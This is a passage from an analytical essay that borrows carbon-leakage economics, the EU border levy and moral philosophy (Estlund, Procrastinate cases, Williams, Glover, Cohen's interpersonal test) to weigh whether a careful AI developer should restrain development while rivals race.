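The first two rows are not independent, because 14 of Branger and Quirion's 25 studies appeared in the journal issue that presented the Forum's results. Branger and Quirion also warn that modellers compare their results with earlier ones and can adjust their settings, which may make the estimates look more consistent than they should.

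The third row has a higher mean partly because it includes more models of single industries or energy markets. Models of the whole economy gave leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower. Industries that can easily relocate or lose customers tend to leak more. For example, *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives illustrative rates of 25–30% or much higher for European steel.

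Leakage also falls as more countries take part. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, covering another 10% of world emissions lowers the estimated leakage rate by about 4.7 percentage points. One of the studies they reviewed found that if China joined the EU's efforts, leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3%. An AI company that pauses alone is more like a single steelmaker than a coalition of rich countries, so its leakage rate may be higher than the averages in the table.

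A few estimates exceed 100%. Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, found rates as high as 130%, which would mean that climate policy in rich countries raised world emissions. Unlike most models, his assumed that large factories had lower costs per unit, that companies in heavy industry responded strategically to each other, and that customers didn't care which country a product came from. A small change in costs could therefore move a lot of production abroad.

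The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) called such high rates unlikely. Heavy industry that could move abroad produced only 15–20% of rich countries' carbon dioxide emissions, and governments usually exempted or protected it. Transport costs and differences between products also favoured local producers. More typical forecasts of leakage under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions limits for industrialised countries, were about 11%.

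AI has fewer of these protections. Customers can switch to another company's model without paying to ship it, and the model from one large training run can serve any number of them. Babiker's assumptions may therefore fit AI better than steel.

Researchers have also looked for leakage after climate policies took effect. Chen and colleagues pooled the more reliable studies of emissions trading and found no statistically significant effect on international trade. They also found no significant tendency overall for companies to shift emissions to their own unregulated subsidiaries, although some Chinese companies did. However, four studies, with evidence from both Europe and China, together showed that emissions trading leads companies to invest more outside the regulated area.

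The trade results are weaker evidence than they seem. Most cover years when the EU gave vulnerable industries many free permits, so these industries had little reason to leave. Studies of particular companies or trade flows can't estimate leakage for the whole economy, and they miss the extra fuel other countries burn when fuel prices fall. The investment results suggest that studies covering only the first few years could miss some leakage. A study of an AI pause might likewise find that few customers left in the first month, even if investors had begun moving money to rivals.

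### Cutting first and negotiating later

Governments may also change their climate policies when another country cuts. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, modelled this response. Each country reduces emissions until the benefit to itself of one more tonne equals the cost:

Bᵢ′(X) = Cᵢ′(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is country i's emissions reduction, X is the total across all countries, and Bᵢ′ and Cᵢ′ are the benefit and cost to country i of a slightly larger reduction. The benefit of another tonne falls as X rises, since the worst damage has been avoided. So if one country does more than its own interest requires, the others do less.

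Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, worked out a version with five countries. If they all follow their own interests, the first cuts 30 units and the others cut 47 each, for a total of 218. If the first cares more about the environment and cuts 40, the others cut 46 each, and the total cut rises to 224. The first country cuts 10 units more and the others together cut four fewer, so the leakage rate is 40%. In Hoel's model this kind of leakage always stays below 100%, so a unilateral cut still reduces total emissions.

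The result can change if the countries negotiate afterwards. A country that has already cut its emissions has a weaker bargaining position, because the others will benefit from the cut even if the talks fail. Hoel showed that total emissions can then be higher than if the country had not cut first.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that country A is willing to cut its emissions by up to 50 units, and country B will match whatever A offers in negotiations. If A waits for the talks, both cut 50 and the total is 100. If A cuts 30 beforehand, it has only 20 left to offer, so B cuts 20 and the total is 70. A cuts 50 in both cases, but B cuts 30 less when A acts early.

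An AI company that stops before anyone has agreed on a common rule could make the same mistake. Anthropic's waiting period for new models may avoid it because it is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone, so most of the restraint he wants is still to be negotiated.

But a lone cut can also improve other countries' policies. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, supposes that one country learns that cutting emissions is cheap, and that costs are similar elsewhere. Other countries have no reason to believe an announcement, but a large cut may convince them, because a country with high costs would not make it. In Brandt (2013), a lone cut instead reveals that the damage from pollution is high. A costly AI pause might similarly convince rivals that a developer has found something alarming in its models, especially if the rivals' models are built in much the same way.

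Brandt adds a warning to the earlier model. The country that goes first is probably the one most optimistic about how others will respond, so it is likely to be disappointed. The same may be true of the AI company most willing to pause.

Sturm and Weimann tested whether leading by example encourages cooperation by having 120 economics students play countries in groups of five for ten rounds. In half the groups, one player chose first and the others saw that choice before making theirs. These leaders often began close to the level that was best for the whole group, but most followers took advantage of them. In the simulated AI race described earlier, by contrast, people tended to match their opponent's last choice. A follower in a group of five could leave cooperation to the three other followers, but the race had only two players, so no one else could respond to a safe choice.

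### The EU's border levy

The EU now has a border levy, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, on imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). According to Neder's *A guide to the EU CBAM* (2026), the EU created the levy to replace the free permits that had protected its own producers from competitors with lower carbon costs.

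Importers became liable for the levy on 1 January 2026. They have to buy certificates for the emissions from making their goods, at a price based on the EU's permit auctions. Certificates cost €75.36 per tonne for the first quarter of 2026 (Balkan Green Energy News, 2026) and €75.28 for the second (Argus Media, *CBAM certificate price at €75.28/t CO2e in 2Q26*, 2026). Importers have until 30 September 2027 to hand in the certificates for 2026, so the levy's effect on emissions is still unclear.

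EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* gives the formula for what an importer owes, which amounts to:

charge = (emissions − free allowance) × certificate price − carbon price already paid

Suppose that making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the free allowance is 1.3 tonnes (both numbers are invented). At the second-quarter price, the importer owes 0.7 × €75.28, or about €53. If the producer has already paid €10 in carbon tax at home, the importer owes about €43.

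This deduction gives other governments a reason to adopt a carbon price, since they can then keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. In November 2026 the European Commission set detailed rules for the deduction, which explicitly include Turkey's trading system (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). Iceland and Norway will join the levy in January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026).

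A manufacturer can currently avoid the levy by importing a finished product instead of the steel to make one. On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend it to 417 such products from 2028. The deal still needs formal adoption. It includes an "emergency brake" for when prices spike (Silva, 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*).

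Even a levy without gaps would not stop all leakage, because fossil fuel would still become cheaper abroad. In the Energy Modeling Forum's comparison, a border adjustment lowered the average leakage rate only from 12% to 8%. It also moved much of the cost to countries outside the coalition. Without it, the coalition lost three times as much income as other countries, but with it the losses were equal. The Harvard Project on Climate Agreements says such pressure could either persuade other countries to cooperate or start a trade conflict.

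### From carbon to AI

To apply the leakage rate to AI, count units of AI development instead of tonnes of carbon. Let L be the leakage rate, so that rivals do L extra units of development for each unit the careful developer gives up. Let m be the risk from a unit of rival development divided by the risk from a unit of the careful developer's. If the careful developer gives up D units, each with risk r, then

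risk removed = D × r

risk added = (L × D) × (m × r)

change in total risk = D × r × (L × m − 1)

Restraint therefore increases total risk if L × m is greater than 1. The table shows what happens when the careful developer removes 10 units of risk from its own work and 30% of the development leaks:

| L | m | L × m | Risk added by rivals | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | −7 |
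| 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 6 | −4 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 12 | +2 |

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. So m is always 1 for carbon, and climate policy backfires only if leakage exceeds 100%. Restraint by an AI developer can backfire at a much lower leakage rate if its rivals are dangerous enough.

The two cases are more alike if one measures leakage in tonnes of steel rather than carbon. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes less steel, and foreign factories make 60 tonnes more but emit twice as much carbon per tonne. Only 60% of the production has leaked, but the carbon leakage rate is 120%. The foreign factories' higher emissions per tonne correspond to m. Engineers can measure a factory's emissions, but nobody has a comparable measure of the danger from an AI company's work.

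A developer that claims its restraint would do harm is making a claim about both the leakage rate and how dangerous its rivals' work is compared with its own. If their work is only slightly more dangerous, restraint does harm only if almost everything the developer gives up leaks to them. If only 30% leaks, their work would have to be more than 3.3 times as dangerous for restraint to do harm.

Economists have published estimates of carbon leakage ranging from 5% to 90%, even though they have detailed data on trade and energy. L could be similarly uncertain. At a leakage rate of 5%, restraint would backfire only if rivals were more than 20 times as dangerous. That threshold falls to four times at 25% and about 1.1 times at 90%.

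A developer that holds back can influence how much capability leaks to its rivals. If it gives up its chips, rivals may buy them, much as other countries burn the fuel that a climate policy saves. If chipmakers can't increase production quickly, almost all of that computing power could go to rivals, just as other emitters use the permits that one emitter gives up under a fixed cap. A developer that keeps its chips and researchers but moves them to safety work avoids this. It might also cause some negative leakage, if its safety projects attract people who would otherwise have made a rival's models more capable.

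### Where the comparison fails

Carbon leakage concerns amounts, but AI companies also compete to lead. If the careful developer loses first place, another company gains it, even if that company does no extra work. In that sense leadership always leaks completely, so L was 1 in the two-developer example. The rival's system was 1.25 times as dangerous as the careful developer's unrestrained one, so L × m was 1.25. Moderate restraint still reduced total risk, because it also made the careful developer's own system safer. The formula omits this benefit because it treats restraint only as doing less.

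Shared knowledge also has different effects in the two cases. Cleaner technology developed under a carbon price helps other countries emit less, but much of what spreads from an AI leader to its followers makes their models more capable. A leader that stops may therefore slow its followers down, as in Gan's model, and L could be negative for a time. Safety research spreads too, and it lowers m. With L at 0.3 and m at 4, L × m is 1.2 and restraint is harmful. If rivals adopted enough of the careful developer's safety research to lower m to 3, L × m would be 0.9 and restraint would help.

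The formula also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the amount of development. This is a reasonable approximation for a small change in carbon emissions, but AI may become much more dangerous once it reaches a certain threshold, such as being able to take over computers faster than people can respond. A large amount of leaked development might then do little harm if it were spread over many companies that stayed below the threshold, while a small amount could be disastrous if it helped one company reach it.

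Nobody has measured L for AI. Measuring it would require a unit of development and an estimate of what rivals would have done without the restraint. Customers, computing power and research staff are easier to count, but each would give a different value of L. For example, a company might lose many customers during a pause while its rivals' research barely sped up.

### A border levy for AI

The closest counterpart to the EU's levy would be a rule that every AI system sold in a country must meet the same safety standards, wherever its developer is based. Customers could not avoid the cost of those standards by switching to a careless rival. The government could also recognise equivalent rules abroad, as the EU deducts carbon prices paid in other countries. This would give other governments a reason to adopt such rules.

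A company can't impose such a rule on its rivals, although large customers could do something similar by refusing to buy from developers that don't meet a standard. The rule would also have to cover how a developer trains, tests and uses its models internally, because an accident such as the July 2026 breach at OpenAI can happen before a model goes on sale. The EU's carbon charge similarly covers the emissions from making imported steel, even though the steel itself is harmless when it arrives. Enforcing the AI rule would require inspections or reliable reports from foreign companies, and some would refuse. Shutting those companies out of the market would reduce their revenue, but they could continue developing dangerous systems with money from elsewhere.

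## Are rivals' expected violations a fact to plan around or a wrong to condemn?

Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem treats the unmet condition as fixed, so it does not account for choices that could have been made differently, such as a company's decision to turn safety inspectors away. Step 2 of the argument about AI puts other people's decisions in the place of that fixed condition.

Amodei reasoned this way about governments in an essay earlier in 2026. If every company in the democratic countries stopped or slowed down, he wrote, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". Given AI's great economic and military value and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce a pause, he could not see how anyone would persuade those countries to stop.

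His prediction may well be right, and if so, democratic countries should take it into account. But it doesn't follow that authoritarian countries have no duty to stop.

### Cannot and will not

Most philosophers accept that people have no duty to do what they cannot do. But a prediction that someone will not do something does not show that they are unable to do it. Estlund (2020) notes in *Precis of Utopophobia* that he will never dance like a chicken during a lecture, although he easily could.

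Rivals could have a duty to stop even if they were too greedy or fearful to bring themselves to do it. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, imagines Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the road because he is too selfish to dispose of it properly. On Estlund's definition, a person is able to do something when they would tend to succeed if they tried and didn't give up. Bill is able to dispose of his rubbish properly in this sense, so he still has a duty not to dump it. If a queue formed behind Bill and everyone in it pleaded selfishness too, each of them would still have that duty, however long the queue. In the same way, a company can't cancel its own duty by pointing out that the whole industry is racing.

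Selfishness is a poor excuse, but some motives reduce blame. Suppose someone is too frightened to cross a glass bridge high above a canyon, even though crossing would save several lives. Estlund accepts that the fear may excuse this person, although the duty to cross remains. The excuse would be much weaker if the same person could overcome the fear to save a cat. Likewise, a company that says competition prevents it from delaying a model for safety has a weak excuse if it has delayed other models for commercial reasons.

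Wiens disagrees with Estlund about Bill's kind of case. He thinks justice can demand something only if some person or group has the motivation to do it. In *Reply to Wiens* (2015), Estlund defends his view that people may be able to do what they can't bring themselves to do. Southwood thinks Estlund's argument fails but that it suggests another way to resist appeals to human nature. This dispute matters little for the leading American companies. Hassabis and Amodei have both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors joined, so they can evidently bring themselves to stop if their competitors do too.

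Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, reach a similar test by asking when an option is feasible. They define feasibility as a reasonable probability of success if the agent tries, rather than as likelihood alone, and they apply this to companies and governments as well as to people. A father who is too lazy to get up on Saturday will almost certainly miss his daughter's hockey game, but going is feasible for him. Someone with no medical training who attempts brain surgery will almost certainly fail, so the operation isn't feasible for them. Halting a training run is like going to the hockey game, because it doesn't require the rare skills that building advanced AI does.

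However, a company could make itself unable to stop, perhaps by borrowing so much that any delay would bankrupt it. Brennan and Southwood discuss a man who promises to meet a friend at six but goes to a five o'clock film 65 minutes' travel from the meeting place. Once he is in the cinema, he can no longer keep his promise. They hold that feasibility limits what people ought to do much more strictly than how people ought to feel about what they do. On this view, the man may no longer have a duty to meet his friend at six, but he still has good reason to feel guilty.

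In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. They treat feasibility as partly a yes-or-no question and partly a matter of degree. Both parts matter for Amodei's claim. An authoritarian government that tried to stop its AI projects would very probably succeed, so his prediction doesn't release it from a duty to stop. Whether democratic governments could get it to stop is a separate question, and a matter of degree. The value of AI and the difficulty of enforcement both make success less likely.

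One critic of the essay replied that predicting whether countries could cooperate is about as hard as predicting whether AI will turn against people, a question on which Amodei rejects confident pessimism. The critic suggested that willing countries could bargain seriously with the others, that clearer evidence of danger might change minds, and that large data centres and chip factories are hard to hide. Another reader thought developers could disguise their work by spreading it over many sites, and doubted that a slowdown would last more than five to ten years. But even five years is much longer than the 24-month joint pause that lowered the risk to 7% in Gan's scenario. Amodei's reasons are therefore stronger grounds for doubting a permanent halt than for giving up on a temporary one.

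### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers ask whether people should plan around their own expected failures, as well as other people's. They usually discuss this using a case that Holly Smith devised in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986). In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student who is about to apply for jobs asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper.

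- If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student gets a first-rate job.
- If the professor declines, someone else writes mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate job.
- If the professor agrees but never writes the comments, the student gets no job.

The professor could write the comments but, after agreeing to, would freely choose not to. According to actualism, people should choose the act that would lead to the best results, given what they would in fact do afterwards, so the professor should decline. According to possibilism, people should choose the act that belongs to the best course of action they could follow over the rest of their lives, so the professor should agree.

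Both answers have problems. A professor who follows the possibilist's advice and agrees will leave the student with no job. Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional duty to agree, but also a conditional duty to decline if the comments will never get written. Actualism seems to let people escape duties by having bad characters. In an extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to say that he should kill one today, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day.

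Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they hold that Procrastinate ought to say yes and then write, and also that he ought to say no. They avoid contradiction by denying that a duty to do two things together implies a duty to do each of them. Estlund connects this to the theory of second best, and the two pills described earlier follow the same pattern. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter add that Procrastinate can still do everything he ought. The reason for saying no is that he wouldn't write, and that reason would disappear if he said yes and wrote.

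A careful developer faces this puzzle if it plans to stay ahead now and use its lead to slow down later, when AI becomes more dangerous. Staying ahead corresponds to agreeing, and slowing down later corresponds to writing the comments. If the developer would not actually slow down, an actualist would say that the plan gives it no reason to race now, and that it would have to justify racing by what would actually follow. The developer should be as realistic about its own future conduct as it is about its rivals'.

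### When the later choice is somebody else's

Now suppose Procrastinate decides whether to accept the paper, but the comments have to come from a colleague who could write them and won't. Actualists again say that Procrastinate should decline. This time possibilists can agree, because the colleague's writing isn't one of Procrastinate's options. Procrastinate can only accept a paper that nobody will comment on or send the student elsewhere.

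So a careful developer can plan around its rivals' expected violations without first settling the dispute between actualists and possibilists. The complaint that it is using its own bad character as an excuse doesn't apply either, because the bad conduct it expects is its rivals'.

But another person's conduct isn't always fixed. *Deliberative Openness and the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2015) argues that I shouldn't treat conduct as settled if my decision now will affect it, no matter whose conduct it is. If the professor's colleague would write the comments after a reminder, the professor should count "accept and send a reminder" among the options.

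### Three standpoints

In the earlier two-developer example, suppose each company can choose only between no restraint and full restraint. The total risk of catastrophe is then:

| | Rival unrestrained | Rival fully restrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer unrestrained** | 42% | 33–40% |
| **Careful developer fully restrained** | 45.5% | 5% |

The top right figure is a range because the rival's restraint could raise the careful developer's chance of arriving first from 80% to anything up to 100%.

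The careful developer chooses the row. If it is sure that its rival will carry on, it should compare the 42% risk of carrying on with the 45.5% risk of full restraint, and reject full restraint. It has to forecast the rival's conduct as it would the supply of chips, because pretending that the rival will comply would put people at greater risk. The forecast doesn't make the developer blameless, though, since most of the 42% comes from its own system and partial restraint would lower the total.

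The rival can't use the argument from second best, because its own restraint lowers the risk whatever the careful developer does. It also can't justify carrying on by predicting that it will, because actualists and possibilists agree that people making a decision must treat its outcome as open. The same prediction is useful evidence for the careful developer, and G. A. Cohen's interpersonal test builds on the fact that a reason can be available to one speaker and not another.

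For the two companies together, the best outcome is the 5% in the bottom right, and each is able to do its part. Dietz (2016), in *What We Together Ought to Do*, defends judgments of this kind with a case from Allan Gibbard. Two industrialists each hold a supply of a chemical that could reverse global warming. If both release it, the climate recovers; if neither does, millions of people die; and if only one does, the result is far worse. Suppose each will refuse whatever the other does. Then neither should release the chemical alone, but it seems obvious that they shouldn't both refuse. Dietz concludes that the two as a group ought to release it, and that each has a reason to do their part only if the other will.

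These judgments don't conflict, because they answer different questions. The careful developer must decide what to do if its rival carries on, while the rival must decide whether to carry on. Together, the two companies could choose any cell of the table. Even if both ought to hold back, it doesn't follow that the careful developer ought to hold back alone, just as a duty to agree and write doesn't imply a duty to agree and do nothing.

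Estlund calls a requirement concessive if it takes somebody's wrongdoing for granted. The careful developer's reason for rejecting full restraint is concessive, since it would disappear if the rival complied. The requirement that both hold back doesn't depend on anyone's wrongdoing and still applies when the rival violates it. A developer that appeals to its rival's conduct therefore has to keep checking what the rival is doing and be ready to stop if the rival stops.

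### Can a group have duties?

The group's duty is the easiest of the three to doubt. Estlund gives the example of two doctors, Slice and Patch. A patient will die unless Slice operates and Patch stitches the wound, and surgery without stitches would make the death agonising. Both doctors are going golfing whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't operate, because Patch won't stitch the wound, and Patch has no wound to stitch. Neither doctor seems to be at fault, yet the patient has surely been wronged.

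Estlund's solution is that a wrong can exist without any one agent having violated a duty. He proposes a "plural requirement" on Slice and Patch, which has three parts:

1. If Slice cuts, Patch has a duty to stitch.
2. If Patch will stitch, Slice has a duty to cut.
3. It ought to be the case that Slice cuts and Patch stitches.

Without the third part, the doctors would satisfy the requirement by both playing golf. Dietz doesn't think it is enough to say what ought to be the case, because people also say that about misfortunes nobody can prevent. The industrialists could act together, so he assigns the reason to them as a group. Either account lets people criticise an industry even when each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would make things worse.

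Several companies may each believe that they are the careful one. If each treats the others' conduct as a circumstance to plan around, none accepts responsibility for the race. But a company can be mistaken about being the careful one. In the table, the rival's restraint reduces the risk whatever the careful developer does, so the rival would be wrong to reason the same way as that developer. If the companies are in the same position as Slice and Patch, the plural requirement still applies to them.

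A more serious objection is that a group may be unable to meet a standard even if each member can do their part. Estlund says a society can meet a standard *only if* its members are able to do their parts, which leaves open whether their separate abilities are enough. *Feasibility*, a paper on individual and collective action, argues that some collective requirements seem feasible but aren't. Dietz's own argument covers only people who could make a sincere agreement and trust each other to keep it. Rival AI companies may lack that trust, and rival states may have even less of it.

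This objection applies to what the group can achieve immediately. Companies that can't yet trust each other's promises may still be able to admit inspectors or agree on what would count as a violation. If those steps would make joint restraint possible, the companies' current lack of trust is a reason to take them.

Brennan and Southwood also warn against changing what "we" means in the middle of an argument. "We could stop" may be true of all AI developers together but false of the American companies, which can't stop anyone else. The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. Amodei wrote that he couldn't see how "we" could convince authoritarian countries to stop. That "we" excludes those countries, so even if he is right, all the countries together could still stop.

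### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

A forecast about rivals can also influence them. Suppose two companies would each hold back if they thought there was at least an even chance that the other would. If each puts that chance at 30%, both carry on, and both feel their pessimism was justified. But if each had put it at 60%, both would have held back, and their optimism would have seemed just as justified. A pessimistic forecast that comes true therefore doesn't prove the violation was inevitable.

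If a leading developer publicly predicts that its rivals will never stop, they may infer that the developer won't stop either, and politicians may decide that negotiations are a waste of time. How much such statements matter is unknown, and they would make no difference to a rival determined to race anyway. The developer can share a pessimistic forecast and reduce the damage by also announcing what it would do if its rivals complied.

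In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Before the end of the year he was calling for a slowdown himself, though not a complete stop. His change of mind shows that a forecast of what is possible can be out of date within months if the political climate changes, though it doesn't show that authoritarian countries would join a slowdown.

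### Forecasts a developer can change

Suppose the careful developer in the table might persuade its rival by example. If it restrains itself fully, the rival will do the same with probability p. If it doesn't, the rival will certainly carry on. The expected risk from full restraint is then

5% × p + 45.5% × (1 − p) = 45.5% − 40.5% × p

This is below 42%, the risk with no restraint, if p is more than about 9%. It is below 37.5%, the risk with the best partial restraint, if p is more than about 20%. So in this example, full restraint can be the developer's best choice even when its rival probably won't follow.

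The developer could also combine partial restraint with lobbying or bargaining for a common rule. If that had a 10% chance of getting both companies to adopt full restraint, the expected risk would be about 34%. Full restraint by the developer alone would then be better only if the rival had more than a 28% chance of following its example. The choice depends on how likely each approach is to change the rival's mind. A developer that has already stopped may have less to offer in negotiations, as in Hoel's model of climate talks.

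Companies can miss better options by asking only whether to pause. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a person who can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home. If he didn't gamble, he would kill someone. Comparing only gambling with not gambling therefore suggests that he should gamble, even though going to work would be best. Similarly, carrying on may be better than a full pause that nobody follows, while partial restraint combined with serious lobbying is better than both.

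Developers do not know these probabilities precisely, and their interests may distort their estimates. A company that profits from continuing development has a motive to believe that its rivals cannot be persuaded to pause. If it has never offered them a conditional pause or asked its government to seek one, it has little evidence that they would refuse.

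## "Others will build it anyway" and the interpersonal test

A developer that can't persuade its rivals to stop may argue that its own work does no harm, because somebody worse would otherwise do it. Philosophers discussed this argument decades ago, mostly in connection with weapons research.

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, imagined George, a new chemistry PhD who can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but the older chemist points out that if George refuses, the job will certainly go to someone without his scruples, who would probably pursue the research with greater zeal.

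The older chemist is making two claims:

- **No difference.** The research will go ahead whether or not George takes part, so he does no harm by accepting.
- **Improvement.** The other chemist would do more harm than George, so George does some good by accepting.

As with futile and harmful restraint, the first claim supports at most a permission. The second could support a duty, but it needs more evidence, in this case about the other chemist.

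Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's well-being, should tell George to accept. Williams objected that their reasoning leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* emphasises that he did not conclude that George must refuse.

An AI developer has a weaker case for taking part than George does. There is only one job at the laboratory, so George keeps the zealous chemist out by taking it. A company that builds a powerful AI system doesn't stop its rivals from building theirs, unless finishing first ends the race. Otherwise it adds a dangerous system without replacing one. George would also do less harm than the chemist just by working less hard. A careful developer can't do that, because to take its rivals' place it has to be about as fast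 as they are and also safer.

### Would somebody else really do it?

Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) discusses a scientist who admits that his country shouldn't be developing chemical and biological weapons but says, truthfully, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover warned that if we accept this excuse, which a hired killer could also use because someone else will always take the job, it is hard to think of a wrong it wouldn't cover.

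A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover didn't think this helped. If every scientist took such a job whenever an equally qualified one otherwise would, the answer would be the same as for a single scientist. If the question leaves out what other people will do, it can lead to terrible advice. For example, it could lead a country facing armed enemies to disarm alone and be destroyed.

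Glover found it more promising to look at side effects. The scientist could look for more useful research, which the next applicant might not bother to do. Refusing on principle might make weapons work slightly less respectable, and would let the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. One refusal might also encourage a second, and the two might encourage more, which Glover called a spiral. But he conceded that side effects don't always favour refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have good reason to accept.

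Williams thought George was too obscure to set an example, and that other chemists had probably already made up their minds. Neither point clearly applies to a leading AI company. Rivals, investors and governments watch what it does, so its decision to continue development may help convince them that continuing is acceptable.

People also tend to overestimate how replaceable they are. MacAskill's *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014) used replaceability to defend taking a lucrative but morally controversial job and giving the earnings to charity. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had made similar suggestions, but it gave replaceability less weight in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It noted that an employer may be unable to find anyone else at the same salary, and that the best candidate is often much better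 than the next one.

Being the best candidate for a job is a reason to refuse it if the work is harmful, because the best weapons scientist would do more damage than the runner-up. The same goes for companies. A developer can't easily claim both that it leads the field and that the field would advance just as fast without it.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the laboratory could fill George's job if he refused, and that the other chemist would do 1.5 times as much harm as George. Refusing would then lead, on average, to 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 times as much harm as accepting, so George should refuse even though his replacement would be worse. The same calculation applies to leakage, where restraint did harm only if L × m was greater than 1.

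The replacement argument can also hide the harm that a whole industry does. In mortgage securitisation (the business of bundling home loans and selling them to investors), the bankers were not replaceable as a group, even if each one was individually. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre criticised MacAskill by arguing that everyone in the business would have to give more money to charity than they had ever made to undo the harm they had caused.

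### The kidnapper's argument

Even when the facts support the replacement argument, it matters who is using it. G. A. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, showed why with the example of a kidnapper who tells a child's parents:

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. You won't get your child back unless you pay me.
3. So you should pay me.

Both premises are true, and a friend of the parents could decently give them the same advice. But the kidnapper can't offer it as a justification, because he makes the second premise true. If the parents ask why they won't get their child back otherwise, he has no acceptable answer, whereas their friend could blame the kidnapper.

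Cohen turned this into the interpersonal test. Most arguments for a policy include a premise about how some people will behave. The test is whether the argument would still justify the policy if any member of society, including the people whose behaviour it mentions, presented it to any other member. The argument fails if those people couldn't justify their behaviour.

Cohen's real target was an argument for cutting taxes on the rich. In 1988 the British government cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Supporters of such cuts said that talented people would work harder if they kept more of their income, and that this would benefit the poor. Cohen imagined the rich saying this to the poor: if you raise our taxes, we will work less, and you will be worse off. The poor could ask why the rich would work less, since the rich would still be much better off than them if they kept working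 as hard. Cohen thought most of the rich would struggle to answer. He made an exception for people whose work is so gruelling that only high pay makes up for it.

He also noticed how people avoid the question. British academics who wanted higher pay would warn that "academics will go abroad", even when they themselves were thinking of leaving. If they had said "we'll go abroad", someone might have asked whether they should. "AI will be built anyway" is even more evasive, because it doesn't mention anyone who could be asked to justify building it.

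### The same argument from different speakers

The replacement argument for AI has a similar form:

1. Powerful AI should be as safe as possible.
2. If the careful developer stops, less careful rivals will build it more dangerously.
3. So the careful developer should carry on.

When the careful developer tells the public that others will build it anyway, it is in roughly the position of the parents. It is responding to somebody else's bad conduct, and if asked about that conduct, it can point to its rivals. But the argument also depends on its own system being safer than theirs, which is its responsibility. The public can ask why the system isn't safer still, especially if partial restraint would lower the total risk, as in the original two-developer example.

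The public can also ask why nobody consulted them. In another of Williams's cases, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one. The captives understand the offer and beg Jim to accept, so he could give his reasons to the people he is putting at risk. An AI developer that imposes a risk on everyone can't assume they would agree to it.

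Suppose the reckless rival tells the careful developer, "We are going to build this whatever you do, so you would be foolish to stop." This may be true and useful to know, just as parents can learn from a ransom demand how to get their child back. But the rival can't use this argument to justify the race, because it could stop, and then the premise that it will build anyway would be false.

The argument fails Cohen's test because it fails when the rival makes it, even if the careful developer is blameless. Failing the test means that someone whose behaviour the argument relies on is acting without justification, and it directs attention to that person. Continuing to build may still be justified, just as Cohen says punishment may be justified even though the crimes that make it necessary are not.

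Some people may not recognise any duty to explain themselves. Cohen recalls that British governments in the 1960s and 1970s had to placate foreign bankers, whom they called the "gnomes of Zurich", without expecting to call them to account. A company might treat a hostile state the same way. It has less excuse for treating another company in its own country like that, since one government could bind them both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. A government can make that argument about foreign companies, but it can't treat a race between its own companies as inevitable when it has the power to regulate them.

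The argument is also weaker when the speaker helped start the race. Suppose a company enters the field because it fears a reckless rival, and its success attracts money and talent and prompts the rival to speed up. Five years later, the company says it can't stop because its rival is moving so fast. This may be true, but the company has to answer for its part in making it true. Cohen observes that the further back one traces such a situation, the more options one finds that people have closed off by their own choices.

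The company's past conduct doesn't settle what it should do now. Someone who carelessly starts a fire may be the best person to put it out, and sending them away as a punishment would be absurd. But they owe the neighbours more help than a passer-by does. Similarly, a company that sped up the race might owe the world more safety research, or more effort to establish a common rule.

The argument that others will build it anyway is weaker if the company is adding to the danger. A leader can't say that its rival would advance just as fast without it if its discoveries supply much of the rival's progress, as in Gan's two-country scenario. Its risk-taking may also spread to its rivals, as it did between players in the simulated AI race. Fernández Domingos and Han concluded from that experiment that even when people don't underestimate a risk, safety can fail because competition changes how much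 taking the risk is worth to them.

### When every company cites the others

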